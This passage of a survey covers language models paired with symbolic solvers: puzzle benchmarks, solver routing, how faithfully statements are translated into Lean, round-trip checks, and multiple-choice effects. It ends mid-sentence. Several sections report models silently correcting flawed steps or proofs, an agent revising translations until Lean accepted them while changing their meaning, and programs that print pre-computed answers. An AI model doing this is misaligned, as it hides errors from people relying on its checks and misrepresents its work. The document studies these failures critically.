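A constraint solver might first try Ana in house 2. That puts coffee in house 3, so Ben and the milk have to be in house 1, which breaks the last constraint. The solver then backtracks, returning to its earlier choice, and tries Ana in house 1. This satisfies every constraint, with Ana drinking tea, Cleo coffee and Ben milk. A language model working in text has to do the same while keeping track of which conclusions depended on the guess it dropped.

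A puzzle with N houses and M features has (N!)^M possible arrangements, which is only 36 for the example. ZebraLogic, a test of 1,000 such puzzles, ranges from two houses with two features to six houses with six features. The largest puzzles have about 10¹⁷ possible arrangements.

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compares symbolic derivation with learned generation, using GPT-4o on ZebraLogic and several other tests. In the symbolic runs, GPT-4o wrote either Prolog or Python code that called a solver library. Some prompts included one worked example that translated each sentence of a problem into a line of code.

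| Test and language | Chain of thought | Pipeline, no example | Pipeline, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic, Python | 28.2% | 38.1% | 71.7% |
| ZebraLogic, Prolog | 28.2% | 28.9% | 58.8% |
| GSM8K, Python | 94.6% | 87.7% | – |
| GSM-Hard, Python | 69.1% | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| EntailmentBank, Prolog | 81.8% | 27.4% | – |

On ZebraLogic the best pipeline was 43.5 points ahead, but a solver alone gave at most 10 of those points, and the example supplied the rest. Without the example, GPT-4o tended to write a procedure for finding the answer and skipped steps, whereas with it the model stated the clues as constraints and left the search to the solver. CodeLlama-13B, a much weaker model, scored 35.2% with a solver and one example, which was higher than GPT-4o's score with chain of thought.

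Prolog's advantage grew with the size of the puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then at the top of the public ZebraLogic ranking, used chain of thought and solved 62.5% of puzzles with three houses and three features, and 10% of those with four of each. GPT-4o with Prolog solved 90% and 72.5%. But it solved 80% of puzzles with six houses and two features, and none with six houses and three features. One extra feature is unlikely to make translating a puzzle into Prolog so much harder, so Prolog's search probably became too slow.

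GSM8K and GSM-Hard contain the same school arithmetic problems, except that GSM-Hard replaces a number in each with a much larger one. Chain of thought did better than symbolic translation on the original numbers and worse on the large ones. The larger numbers made the calculation harder to do token by token, but they did not make the wording harder to translate.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

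The pattern reverses on EntailmentBank, a set of science questions whose conclusions follow from ordinary English statements, often with the help of facts too obvious to mention. A reader knows that if plants absorb carbon dioxide from the air, less of it remains there. In Prolog, "absorbed by plants" and "reduced" are unrelated symbols until a rule connects them. GPT-4o often left such rules out, so Prolog could not derive the conclusion.

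The drop from 81.8% to 27.4% on EntailmentBank is not directly comparable to the gain on ZebraLogic, because He and Wang gave the model a worked example for the ZebraLogic puzzles but none for EntailmentBank. Without an example, Prolog did no better than chain of thought on the puzzles, so part of the drop may come from poor prompting.

*A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) found a smaller gap in the same direction on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require the system to supply the facts itself, such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. The small model Llama2-7B scored 60.6% with chain of thought, and 54.5% when it wrote out its premises and a second model translated them for a solver. Only 1.5% of questions produced no answer, so most of the loss came from formal statements that ran but were wrong.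 For example, one premise might give a date as "1519" and another as "16th century", which the solver could not compare. Neither method did well, since guessing gives 50% on such questions.

He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem has a large search space and states most of the information needed to solve it. This agrees with the break-even model, in which the solver has an advantage when each translated sentence requires a lot of reasoning. A Zebra puzzle has a few short clues and an enormous number of possible combinations. A science question may need only two or three steps, but the text omits half of the information those steps rely on.

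### Reasoning models on the same puzzles

Since GPT-4o, developers have trained models to write much longer chains of thought. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) repeated the ZebraLogic comparison with several such open models. In their pipeline, NeuralExactCover, the model expresses each clue as a call to a prepared function. They compared it with plain answering and with Logic.py, an earlier pipeline. The figures here are for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, which comes in three forms.

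| Form of Qwen3-4B | Plain answer | NeuralExactCover | Logic.py |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 52.7% | 84.9% | 68.0% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 66.1% | 65.7% | 80.2% |
| Trained for long reasoning | 27.5% | 10.3% | 45.1% |

A pipeline came first in every row, but the winning pipeline varied. The hybrid model's results clearly show He and Wang's pattern. Its plain answers were right on 98% of the smallest puzzles but on none of those with more than 10¹⁰ arrangements. NeuralExactCover still solved about half of the puzzles above that size.

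The low scores in the bottom row probably reflect a limit on output more than any weakness in reasoning. Skaisgiris and colleagues limited each call to 4,096 tokens of output, which a model trained to reason at length can easily use up before it answers. Logic.py had an advantage here because it makes several calls, and the limit applies to each one separately.

NeuralExactCover also relies on every Zebra puzzle having exactly one solution, which is not true of most real questions. The translated clues are too strict if the solver finds no solution and too loose if it finds several, and in either case the model tries again. Dana's case offers no such check, because a wrong rule can also produce a clear answer.

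A reasoning model may also solve the puzzle before it writes any formal statements. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,000 attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B to write programs for four kinds of problem, including ZebraLogic. The researchers prompted the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of attempts the models did some of it in their chain of thought, and in 77% they worked out a complete answer. Among the complete answers the researchers could check, 2% of DeepSeek's were wrong, compared with 11% and 13% for the other two models.

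Most programs then computed the answer from scratch, which wasted effort but did no harm. About 9% copied at least part of the answer from the chain of thought, and some just printed it. Such a program looks like symbolic derivation but gives no more assurance than the chain of thought did. When the earlier answer was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it was right, compared with 32% of the 84 that searched independently.

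If a model solves the problem before it finishes writing the program, the pipeline's score is harder to interpret, because some of the accuracy may come from the model's own reasoning. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the values in the problem with placeholders and supplied the real ones only when the program ran. This removed 97% of the premature solving without lowering accuracy, so these models did not need to know the answer to write a good program.

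None of these puzzle experiments includes the strongest commercial models of 2026. DeepSeek's low error rate suggests that such models would do well on ZebraLogic without a solver. A gap between models and solvers is most likely to remain on the largest puzzles, because the number of possible arrangements can grow much faster than any model's token limit.

### Choosing a solver for each problem

If the better method depends on the problem, a system could choose a method for each problem. It could also choose the solver, which matters a great deal. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) compares two kinds of solver, SMT and answer set programming (ASP), using equivalent prompts. SMT solvers such as Z3 combine true-or-false logic with theories like arithmetic. ASP suits rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly, unless they are penguins", because it can treat a rule as the default until an exception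 applies.

On two sets of large Zebra puzzles, the SMT solver scored higher than ASP, 84.0% to 75.2% on one and 72.2% to 56.2% on the other. On a test of rules with exceptions, ASP scored 92.9% and the SMT solver 35.8%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The SMT solver often returned "unknown" because, in classical logic, nothing follows from a default rule until every exception has been ruled out. Legal and administrative rules are full of defaults and exceptions, so a pipeline could translate them accurately and still fail if it used the wrong solver.

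Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, built a system that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and chooses a method for each question. It reduces the question to a sequence of word types, so "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number. A small automaton learned from examples reads the sequence and sends the question to an arithmetic evaluator, an algebra solver or a logic engine. Word problems go to Phi-4-mini, a small language model from Microsoft.

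This router scored 98.3% on 100 test questions, 25 of each kind. Among systems in which the language model itself decided what to do, Program of Thoughts scored highest, at 72.0%, and most of the gap between the two comes from one kind of question.

| Category | Router | Program of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 96% |
| Algebra | 100% | 88% |
| Logic | 100% | 16% |
| Word problems | 93% | 88% |

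Logic accounts for 21 of the 26 points. The router's logic engine has a parser written for exactly the kind of sentences in the test, such as "All cats are animals", so it didn't need a language model to translate them. Program of Thoughts used Phi-4-mini to turn the same sentences into Python. The result shows how well a hand-built parser works on predictable wording, and it would not carry over to freely written rules.

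The router's accuracy also depended on how many tokens it could use for each word problem. With 512 tokens, its overall score was 98.3%. With 30, it got only 12% of the word problems right, and its overall score was 78.0%. Hand-written routing rules did slightly better than the learned automaton, at 99.0%. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the four categories were easy to tell apart and that 100 questions is a small test.

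In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose among four solvers. They mixed problems from five tests, including ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and the seven-object version of LogicalDeduction. GPT-4o picked the expected solver 98% of the time, and the full system answered 92.1% of the problems correctly. The best result from prompting GPT-4o without a solver was 75.1%. When they assigned solvers at random, accuracy fell to 29.0%.

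Choosing a solver was much easier than translating problems for it. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model, chose the right solver 97.7% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o, but its pipeline answered only 12.6% of the problems, compared with 60.8% for chain of thought. Additional training on GPT-4o's translations raised the pipeline's score to 50.1%, still below chain of thought.

GPT-4o's 17-point gain is best grouped with the early results for Logic-LM and CLOVER, because newer models already score near the maximum on three of the five tests. The comparison for DeepSeek-V3.1 is even weaker evidence. Without a solver or routing advice, the model scored 7.8% on PrOntoQA, where guessing between true and false should give about 50%. A score that low usually means that the grader could not find the answers in the output, so it is a poor measure of the model's reasoning.

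On FOLIO, a test that experts wrote about realistic subjects, the pipeline scored 69.1% with GPT-4o, while the best prompt scored 76.0%. Translation is harder on FOLIO because the sentences are more varied. Chain of thought may also have had unintended help.

### Rules that conflict with what a model has learned

*Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2025) reports that models working on FOLIO use facts from outside the problem. In a question about Novak Djokovic, the chain of thought relied on his being a famous athlete, which the premises did not mention. Using outside facts can raise the score because the premises largely agree with the real world. But the task is to determine whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and reasoning that needs an extra fact doesn't show this.

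The same habit leads to errors when the stated rules differ from what is usual. Wang and colleagues describe a ProofWriter problem in which Claude Sonnet 4 correctly derived that Bob is green and then had to say whether Bob is white. The model reasoned that a person in such puzzles typically has one main colour, and answered "false". No rule excluded a second colour, so the right answer was "unknown". The same model made no mistakes on PrOntoQA, where the categories are nonsense words. This suggests that familiar words can mislead a model that is able to follow the rules.

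In *KCIF*, Murthy, Venkateswaran and colleagues added simple instructions to multiple-choice questions that changed the expected answer, such as increasing a numerical answer or changing the capitalisation of a text answer. Models struggled to apply these instructions and were also distracted by instructions that should have made no difference.

Co and Konuganti's *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* uses a chess variant in which every capture sets off an explosion that also removes the capturing piece and most pieces next to it. Players write moves exactly as in ordinary chess, so a disastrous capture can look like a familiar one in the notation. The paper describes agents that identify a move as unsafe and then play it anyway. A model can therefore state an unfamiliar rule correctly in its chain of thought and still fail to act on it.

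A solver would instead include the explosion in every derivation, unless the translating model had written down the ordinary capture rule because that rule is so familiar.

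## Measuring whether the translation into logic is faithful

Translation is the weak point of a solver pipeline because the solver cannot check whether a formal statement means the same as the original sentence. Faithfulness is also hard to measure. A program can compare two formulas, but to compare a formula with an ordinary sentence, somebody has to decide what the sentence means.

Most of the measurements come from mathematics, where models translate statements into Lean. A translation compiles if Lean accepts its grammar and its parts fit together (it doesn't add a number to a set, for example). Lean can check this without a proof of the statement, but it doesn't compare the translation with the original sentence.

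### Three versions of one theorem

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, use a standard theorem as their example: every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1. The function attains its maximum if its value at some point of the set is at least as large as its value at every other point. Here are three possible translations, where K is a compact set, f is continuous on K, and ∃ means "there is":

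- Version A: if K is not empty, then ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K f(y) ≤ f(x)
- Version B: ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K f(y) ≤ f(x)
- Version C: if K is not empty, then ∀y ∈ K ∃x ∈ K f(y) ≤ f(x)

All three compile, but only Version A is faithful. Version B leaves out "not empty" and is false, because the empty set is compact and has no point where f could reach a maximum. Version C reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", so it is no longer about maxima. It is true of any function on any set, because x can be y.

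Trying to prove the statements would help check Version B, since it has no proof. But a prover would prove Version C almost immediately, so a Lean proof does not show that the statement is the intended one.

The English sentence also leaves out "nonempty". Version B translates it word for word, and mathematicians would reject it because they supply the missing condition themselves. A good translator therefore has to add some unstated conditions without adding others that would change the claim.

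In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19% of one autoformaliser's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning.

### Errors that disappear in translation

*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three failures. All three could happen in Dana's case if an official wrote out some reasoning and a model translated each step for a solver to check.

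- **Error induction** turns a valid step into a false one. The official writes that Dana is a priority case because Dana is retired and has a low income. The translation drops the income, and the conclusion no longer follows.
- **Silent correction** turns an invalid step into a true one. The official writes that Dana is a priority case because Dana is retired. The translation adds the low income, and the solver approves a step that was wrong.
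- **Semantic drift** changes the meaning without changing whether the step is valid. The valid step about Dana's priority becomes "Dana is retired, so Dana is retired".

Silent correction does the most harm when people use a solver to find mistakes, because it hides the mistakes they are looking for.

To measure the first two failures, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. GPT-5.2 changed each step slightly to make it invalid, and eight systems translated both versions into Lean. A prover then tried to prove each formal statement or its negation, so the test needs no reference translation. A proof of an altered step reveals a silent correction, and a refutation of an original step reveals an induced error. The measured rates are lower bounds, because a failure of the prover can hide an error but can't produce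 a false one. The rates also depend on the altered steps being invalid, and a panel of three language models judged that 97.8% of them were.

All four specialised translation models (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) often corrected errors silently. Goedel induced the fewest errors in valid steps but made the most silent corrections on the three harder of the four problem sets. The general-purpose models made fewer silent corrections, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower overall failure rate than Goedel on every set. The specialised models probably make more silent corrections because developers fine-tune them to produce Lean that has a correct proof, which favours a provable statement over an accurate translation of a false one.

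The corrections can be hard to notice. One altered step started from 3ˣ = 5 and reached 51 where the original had 45. Kimina declared x a real number when translating the original step, but a natural number when translating the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is false and implies any conclusion, including 51.

The test cannot detect semantic drift. A translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every valid step and "0 = 1" for every invalid one would get a perfect score.

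Silent correction is also a problem in teaching. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step and returns feedback in plain English. They designed it to leave mistakes in place, because a student gains nothing from a system that repairs a flawed argument and then approves it. Students can also click on a step to read the tool's interpretation in plain English, so they may notice if the translation changed their reasoning.

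### How often a compiling statement is faithful

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. The share of statements that compiled differed from the share that two language models accepted as faithful by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points, depending on the system. The table shows three of the eight systems and two newer models that they added later.

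| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 29.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 12.8 |

The agent had the largest gap, yet it produced almost three times as many accepted translations as GPT-5.2 in one attempt. A small gap may only mean that few statements compiled. Someone who has a statement that compiles needs to know how often such statements are faithful. The models accepted 83% of the compiling statements from GPT-5.2's single attempts, 66% of the agent's and under 40% of those from Kimina-Autoformalizer, a specialised model.

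The agent could search Mathlib (Lean's main library), ask a specialised model for a draft, and read Lean's error messages. Zhang and colleagues switched these tools on and off to measure each one's effect. Error messages alone raised the number of compiling statements from 54 to 203 and the number of accepted ones from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but were judged unfaithful also rose, from 9 to 76, because the agent kept revising until Lean reported no errors, and some of the revisions changed the theorem.

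Solver pipelines that retry after an error message carry the same risk. Retrying raises the execution rate, but some of the repaired translations will run and still be wrong. A high number of attempts can serve as a warning. When the agent had error messages and finished in one or two steps, the judges accepted 82.9% of its translations, but after 19 to 24 steps they accepted only 11.5%.

### How far to trust the judges

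The two judges were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each graded every statement that compiled from 0 to 10, and a translation counted as faithful if both gave it at least 9. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with the majority view of three human reviewers on 59 translations by another system, Aristotle. The rule and the majority agreed on 54 (91.5%). The rule's acceptances were more reliable than its rejections, with the majority confirming 44 of 46 acceptances and 10 of 13 rejections.

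The reviewers also examined all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but failed the rule, and judged 13 of them faithful. Another expert confirmed 67 of 70 translations that both judges had accepted. Together, these results suggest that about 61% of the agent's translations were faithful, close to the automatic figure of 57.7%.

People also disagree about faithfulness. One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of real square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent translated this almost word for word. But Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the formal statement is false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but does not contain the identity. The three reviewers gave the translation scores of 10, 5 and 2.

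GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newer models, and its mistakes seem to account for most of the gap. Claude Opus 5.5, which used Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected and found real errors in only four. They attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2 and some to textbook statements that were false or ambiguous. Lean proofs also showed that nine pairs of translations were equivalent, although GPT-5.2 had graded the two translations in each pair differently.

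This is what one should expect as translators improve and the judge stays the same. Let e be the share of a system's compiling translations that are unfaithful, f the share of faithful ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of unfaithful ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If f and m are both 10%, this comes to 79% for a translator that is wrong 30% of the time, but only 8% for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

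The low error count for the newer models is uncertain. Opus 5.5 helped review its own work, and the review missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues tested it against human labels. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training. Even so, the strongest models probably translate undergraduate mathematics much more faithfully than the agent did.

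More advanced material is harder to translate, partly because Lean may have no definition for the concepts in it. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) collected about 52,000 definitions, theorems, proofs and exercises from 103 graduate textbooks. The best model they tested on theorems and exercises translated 9.8% correctly, meaning that the result compiled and an automatic judge found it faithful. On the 700 items that rest on the longest chains of earlier concepts, the best result was 2.6%. They tested only openly available models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. CriticLean, a model trained to assess Lean translations, was also less accurate on theorem statements from these textbooks (75%) than on an earlier test (86.4%).

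Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean in spring 2026 shows what can go wrong when AI systems do most of the checking. The company announced a library of 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users then read some of them, and one reported that a book contained no accurate formalisations of its target statements, though Meta said it had formalised 56% of them.

### Whether any algorithm could guarantee faithfulness

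Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the problem has no general solution. Their argument uses a sentence that looks trivial to translate. A hypothetical textbook has a numbered list of polynomials p(n, x₁, ..., xₖ) with whole-number coefficients. Its author picks one and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, ..., xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

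The algebra is correct for any number r. But if the equation has a solution for every n, then N doesn't exist, and neither does r. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark in that case. So it would have to work out whether N exists for every polynomial on the list.

No algorithm can do this, or even always tell whether such an equation has a solution for a single n. This follows from the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, and deciding the question for a single n is as hard as the halting problem. A machine that could solve the halting problem could settle any one value of n, but it might have to test infinitely many values without finding one that works. Bastounis and colleagues extend the construction to make the task harder than any given level of a standard scale of unsolvable problems.

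Lean's acceptance doesn't show that a translation is faithful. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for the empty set. A translation that uses this function gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

The argument depends on what a translator is expected to do. A translator could instead make the assumption explicit by writing "there is a smallest such n, and the number r defined from it satisfies the identity". That statement has a clear meaning whether or not N exists, and the translator can write it without knowing. Whoever tries to prove the statement then faces the hard question of whether N exists. On this reading, the result shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a text's definitions succeed, which is weaker than showing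 that no algorithm can express what the text means.

It is also a worst-case result, like the limits on deciding whether a program halts. It rules out a translator that is right about every text and always reaches a decision, but it doesn't establish how often a translator will fail on ordinary texts. It also leaves open the possibility of a translator that sometimes declines to decide. Bastounis and colleagues say that a trustworthy translator would have to report in many cases that it cannot determine whether a faithful translation exists.

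### A checked theorem with a different written proof

Bastounis and colleagues also examine a case where the translation of the theorem is not in dispute. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It released a long written proof and a Lean proof. Many readers would assume that the Lean proof confirms the written one.

A Lean proof need not follow the written proof. Once a theorem's statement is in Lean, a model can search for any proof that Lean accepts, using the written proof only as a guide. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model silently corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. Silent correction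 can therefore occur in the proof as well as in the statement.

The Navier–Stokes material describes in detail two mismatches between the paper and the Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean result needs m + 5 and is therefore weaker. The other mismatch is in an estimate for the pressure. The paper's bound depends on a single measure of the velocity, but the Lean bound also depends on the velocity's gradient and has a different proof.

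These mismatches do not cast doubt on the theorem. A weaker lemma can be enough to prove it, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue that the code doesn't certify the written proof, though they don't claim that proof is wrong. A mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma therefore has to check it separately. OpenAI describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" the paper, which could refer to the main theorems alone.

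The difference affects how much people have to read. To trust a machine-checked theorem, they need to compare its formal statement and definitions with the intended ones. For a famous problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, this is much less work than reading the proof. To trust a written proof because of its Lean version, they would have to compare the two throughout.

### Translating back and forth

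The most systematic remedy works without a reference translation. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested it on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model translates the rule into a formula, using a fixed vocabulary of predicates.
2. In a separate call, the model translates the formula back into English without seeing the original rule.
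3. In another separate call, it translates this English version into a second formula.
4. The solver Z3 looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.
5. If the formulas differ, a model tries to identify the earliest translation that changed the meaning. It redoes that translation and all later ones, and the check runs again, for up to three rounds.

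Amrollahi and colleagues then used a small language model to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. The last two columns show how often it flagged pairs that seemed unrelated or contradictory.

| Rules and model | Passed at first | Passed after repair | Flagged among passing rules | Flagged among failing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
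| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Failing rules were 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely as passing rules to be flagged, so the check is somewhat informative. The repairs also seem to do more than make the two formulas agree. For Claude's traffic rules, the number that passed rose from 67 to 128, while the flagged share among them rose only from 7.5% to 9.4%. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step and nearly always blamed the first translation. When Claude took over only that task, 90.7% of GPT-5.2's traffic rules and 94.7% of its wildlife rules passed.

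However, the solver never compares anything with the original rule. Suppose the first translation of Dana's Rule 1 reads "retired or low income". A correct back-translation will also use "or", a correct second formula will match the first, and the rule will pass. If the second and third translations are perfect, every rule passes, however bad the first translation was. The check probably works as well as it does because a rule that is hard to translate once tends to be hard to translate again. It could become less informative as models improve, because it catches a mistake in the first translation only when a later translation also goes wrong, and that will happen less often.

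A failed check is also weak evidence against the first formula. One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules without knowing the solver's results. Thirteen of the 14 formulas that had passed were faithful, as were eight of the 11 that had failed. In those eight cases, the fault must have come from a later translation. The four unfaithful formulas had only minor errors. The sample is too small to establish a difference between the two groups.

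The rules that no method could repair often contained exceptions, nested conditions, thresholds that depended on another quantity, or concepts missing from the vocabulary. Amrollahi and colleagues also translated each rule separately, although statutes often rely on definitions in other sections.

The equivalence test suits legal rules better than theorems. A rule about priority cases can be true in one situation and false in another, so one rule can be true where a different rule is false. Theorems are true in every situation that satisfies the axioms, which makes any two of them logically equivalent. Version C of the maximum theorem is therefore equivalent to Version A, although their meanings differ completely. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by requiring a proof of each statement that used the other.

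### Checks that use the original wording

Other methods compare the formula with the original sentence more directly. Mohammad and Sheikh have a language model write probes, which are statements that should or should not follow from the original sentence. The model translates the probes into Lean, and a prover tests whether the formula implies each probe and whether each probe implies the formula. Unexpected results suggest that the translation changed the sentence's meaning.

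Several methods were tested on translations with planted errors. All had a false alarm rate of about 3%, except compilation, which had 2%.

| Method | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Checking that the statement compiles | 11.4% |
| Trying to prove the statement | 41.2% |
| Translating it back into English and comparing | 58.9% |
| Asking a language model to judge | 63.3% |
| Probes | 89.6% |

The test favours the probes, because Mohammad and Sheikh designed them to detect the kinds of error they had planted. On 384 unaltered translations written by a model, some faithful and some not, the probe method still agreed with experts better than a language-model judge did. Using the probes to choose among four candidate translations, and to prompt another attempt when all four looked bad, cut the share with a changed meaning from 19.4% to 10.3%.

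The difficulty with theorems also affects probes, because a prover with enough time could prove a true probe without using the candidate, and the probe would then fit any candidate. Mohammad and Sheikh allow 30 seconds per query, which makes this less likely for deep theorems. The method also missed a translation that replaced groups with monoids, a more general algebraic structure, because every probe gave the same result for both.

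Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, translate statements about what Java code should do into formulas. Their tool, Monty, generates several candidate formulas and describes each in English. A language model then checks whether every clause of the description has a counterpart in the original sentence, and vice versa. This check exposed a candidate that required an index to be "less than" the length of a list, and so excluded adding an item at the end. Monty also runs the code on generated inputs to see which candidates hold.

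If two plausible candidates remain, one that the code satisfies and one that it doesn't, Monty finds a concrete case in which they differ and shows it to the programmer, who says which outcome is right. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, the whole procedure raised the share of returned formulas that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks and from 64% to 85% on another. These experiments replaced the programmer with a program that had the correct formula, so the gains assume a programmer who always answers correctly.

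## The same questions with and without answer options

Many reasoning tests, such as ProofWriter, have a fixed set of answers, and broader tests are often multiple-choice. But people who ask a chatbot a question usually need an open answer, which the system has to produce without seeing any options. To measure how much the options matter, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without them and compare its scores.

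### How options can raise a score

The simplest help is luck. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Chance correction rescales a score so that blind guessing counts as zero. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses blindly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy a is then s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives

s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

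Corrected for guessing, a score of 70% on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75, or 60%. This corresponds to a model that can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 right. The correction is larger when there are fewer options. Llama2-7B's score of 60.6% with chain of thought on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions falls to about 21%.

The formula corrects only for blind guessing, but a model that can eliminate some options guesses better than chance. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and can rule out two of the four options on each remaining question. It then guesses right half the time on those, so it scores 70%, or 60% after the correction. Without the options, it could have produced only 40% of the answers.

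Options also let a model work backwards by testing each answer in the problem. For the equation x³ + 2x = 33 with the options 2, 3, 4 and 5, substituting each option is easier than solving the cubic, and 3 fits. A model that calculates a wrong value that isn't listed can also choose the closest option, which may well be the right one.

Other cues come from how people or programs wrote the wrong options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question.

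| Test | Blind guessing | Options without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version with more options | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA, an enlarged version of a science test | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 50% | 83% |

Wrong options written by a language model seem especially easy to spot. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten, which should have made guessing harder. Yet the trained model did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. These figures measure how much information the options contain. An ordinary model may use less of that information, especially when it can also read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

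### News stories and atmospheric calculations

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on details from BBC stories published the same day in six languages, such as the host city of a round of peace talks. Their main study, in February 2026, gave five answer options per question. To see how much the options helped, they asked the questions for one more day, 6 April, both with and without them. This gave 850 pairs of answers, each pair from one chatbot answering the same question both ways.

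The chatbots were right 86.9% of the time with answer options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three language models did the grading. Correcting for chance lowers the score with options to 83.6%, so guessing explains only about 3 points of the 16-point gap. The gap was 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered a smaller set of questions, 13 for Grok 4, and 22 for GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the six chatbots. All six ranked in the same order in both formats.

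Elimination and background knowledge may explain much of the rest. Suzgun and colleagues also tested the models without web search, on questions about events that took place after the models' training had ended. The models still chose the right option for 51% to 61% of the questions, well above the 20% expected from guessing.

The gap can be much wider when the answer is a number. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 670 problems in atmospheric science, each with four options. In one mode, the model saw the options and returned a letter. In the other, it had to write a program that computed the answer to within 5% of the reference value. To allow for the difference in format, Ran and colleagues then corrected the multiple-choice scores for chance and relaxed the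 tolerance to 20%. The table shows four of the six models. The gap is the difference between the corrected multiple-choice score and the computed score at 20% tolerance.

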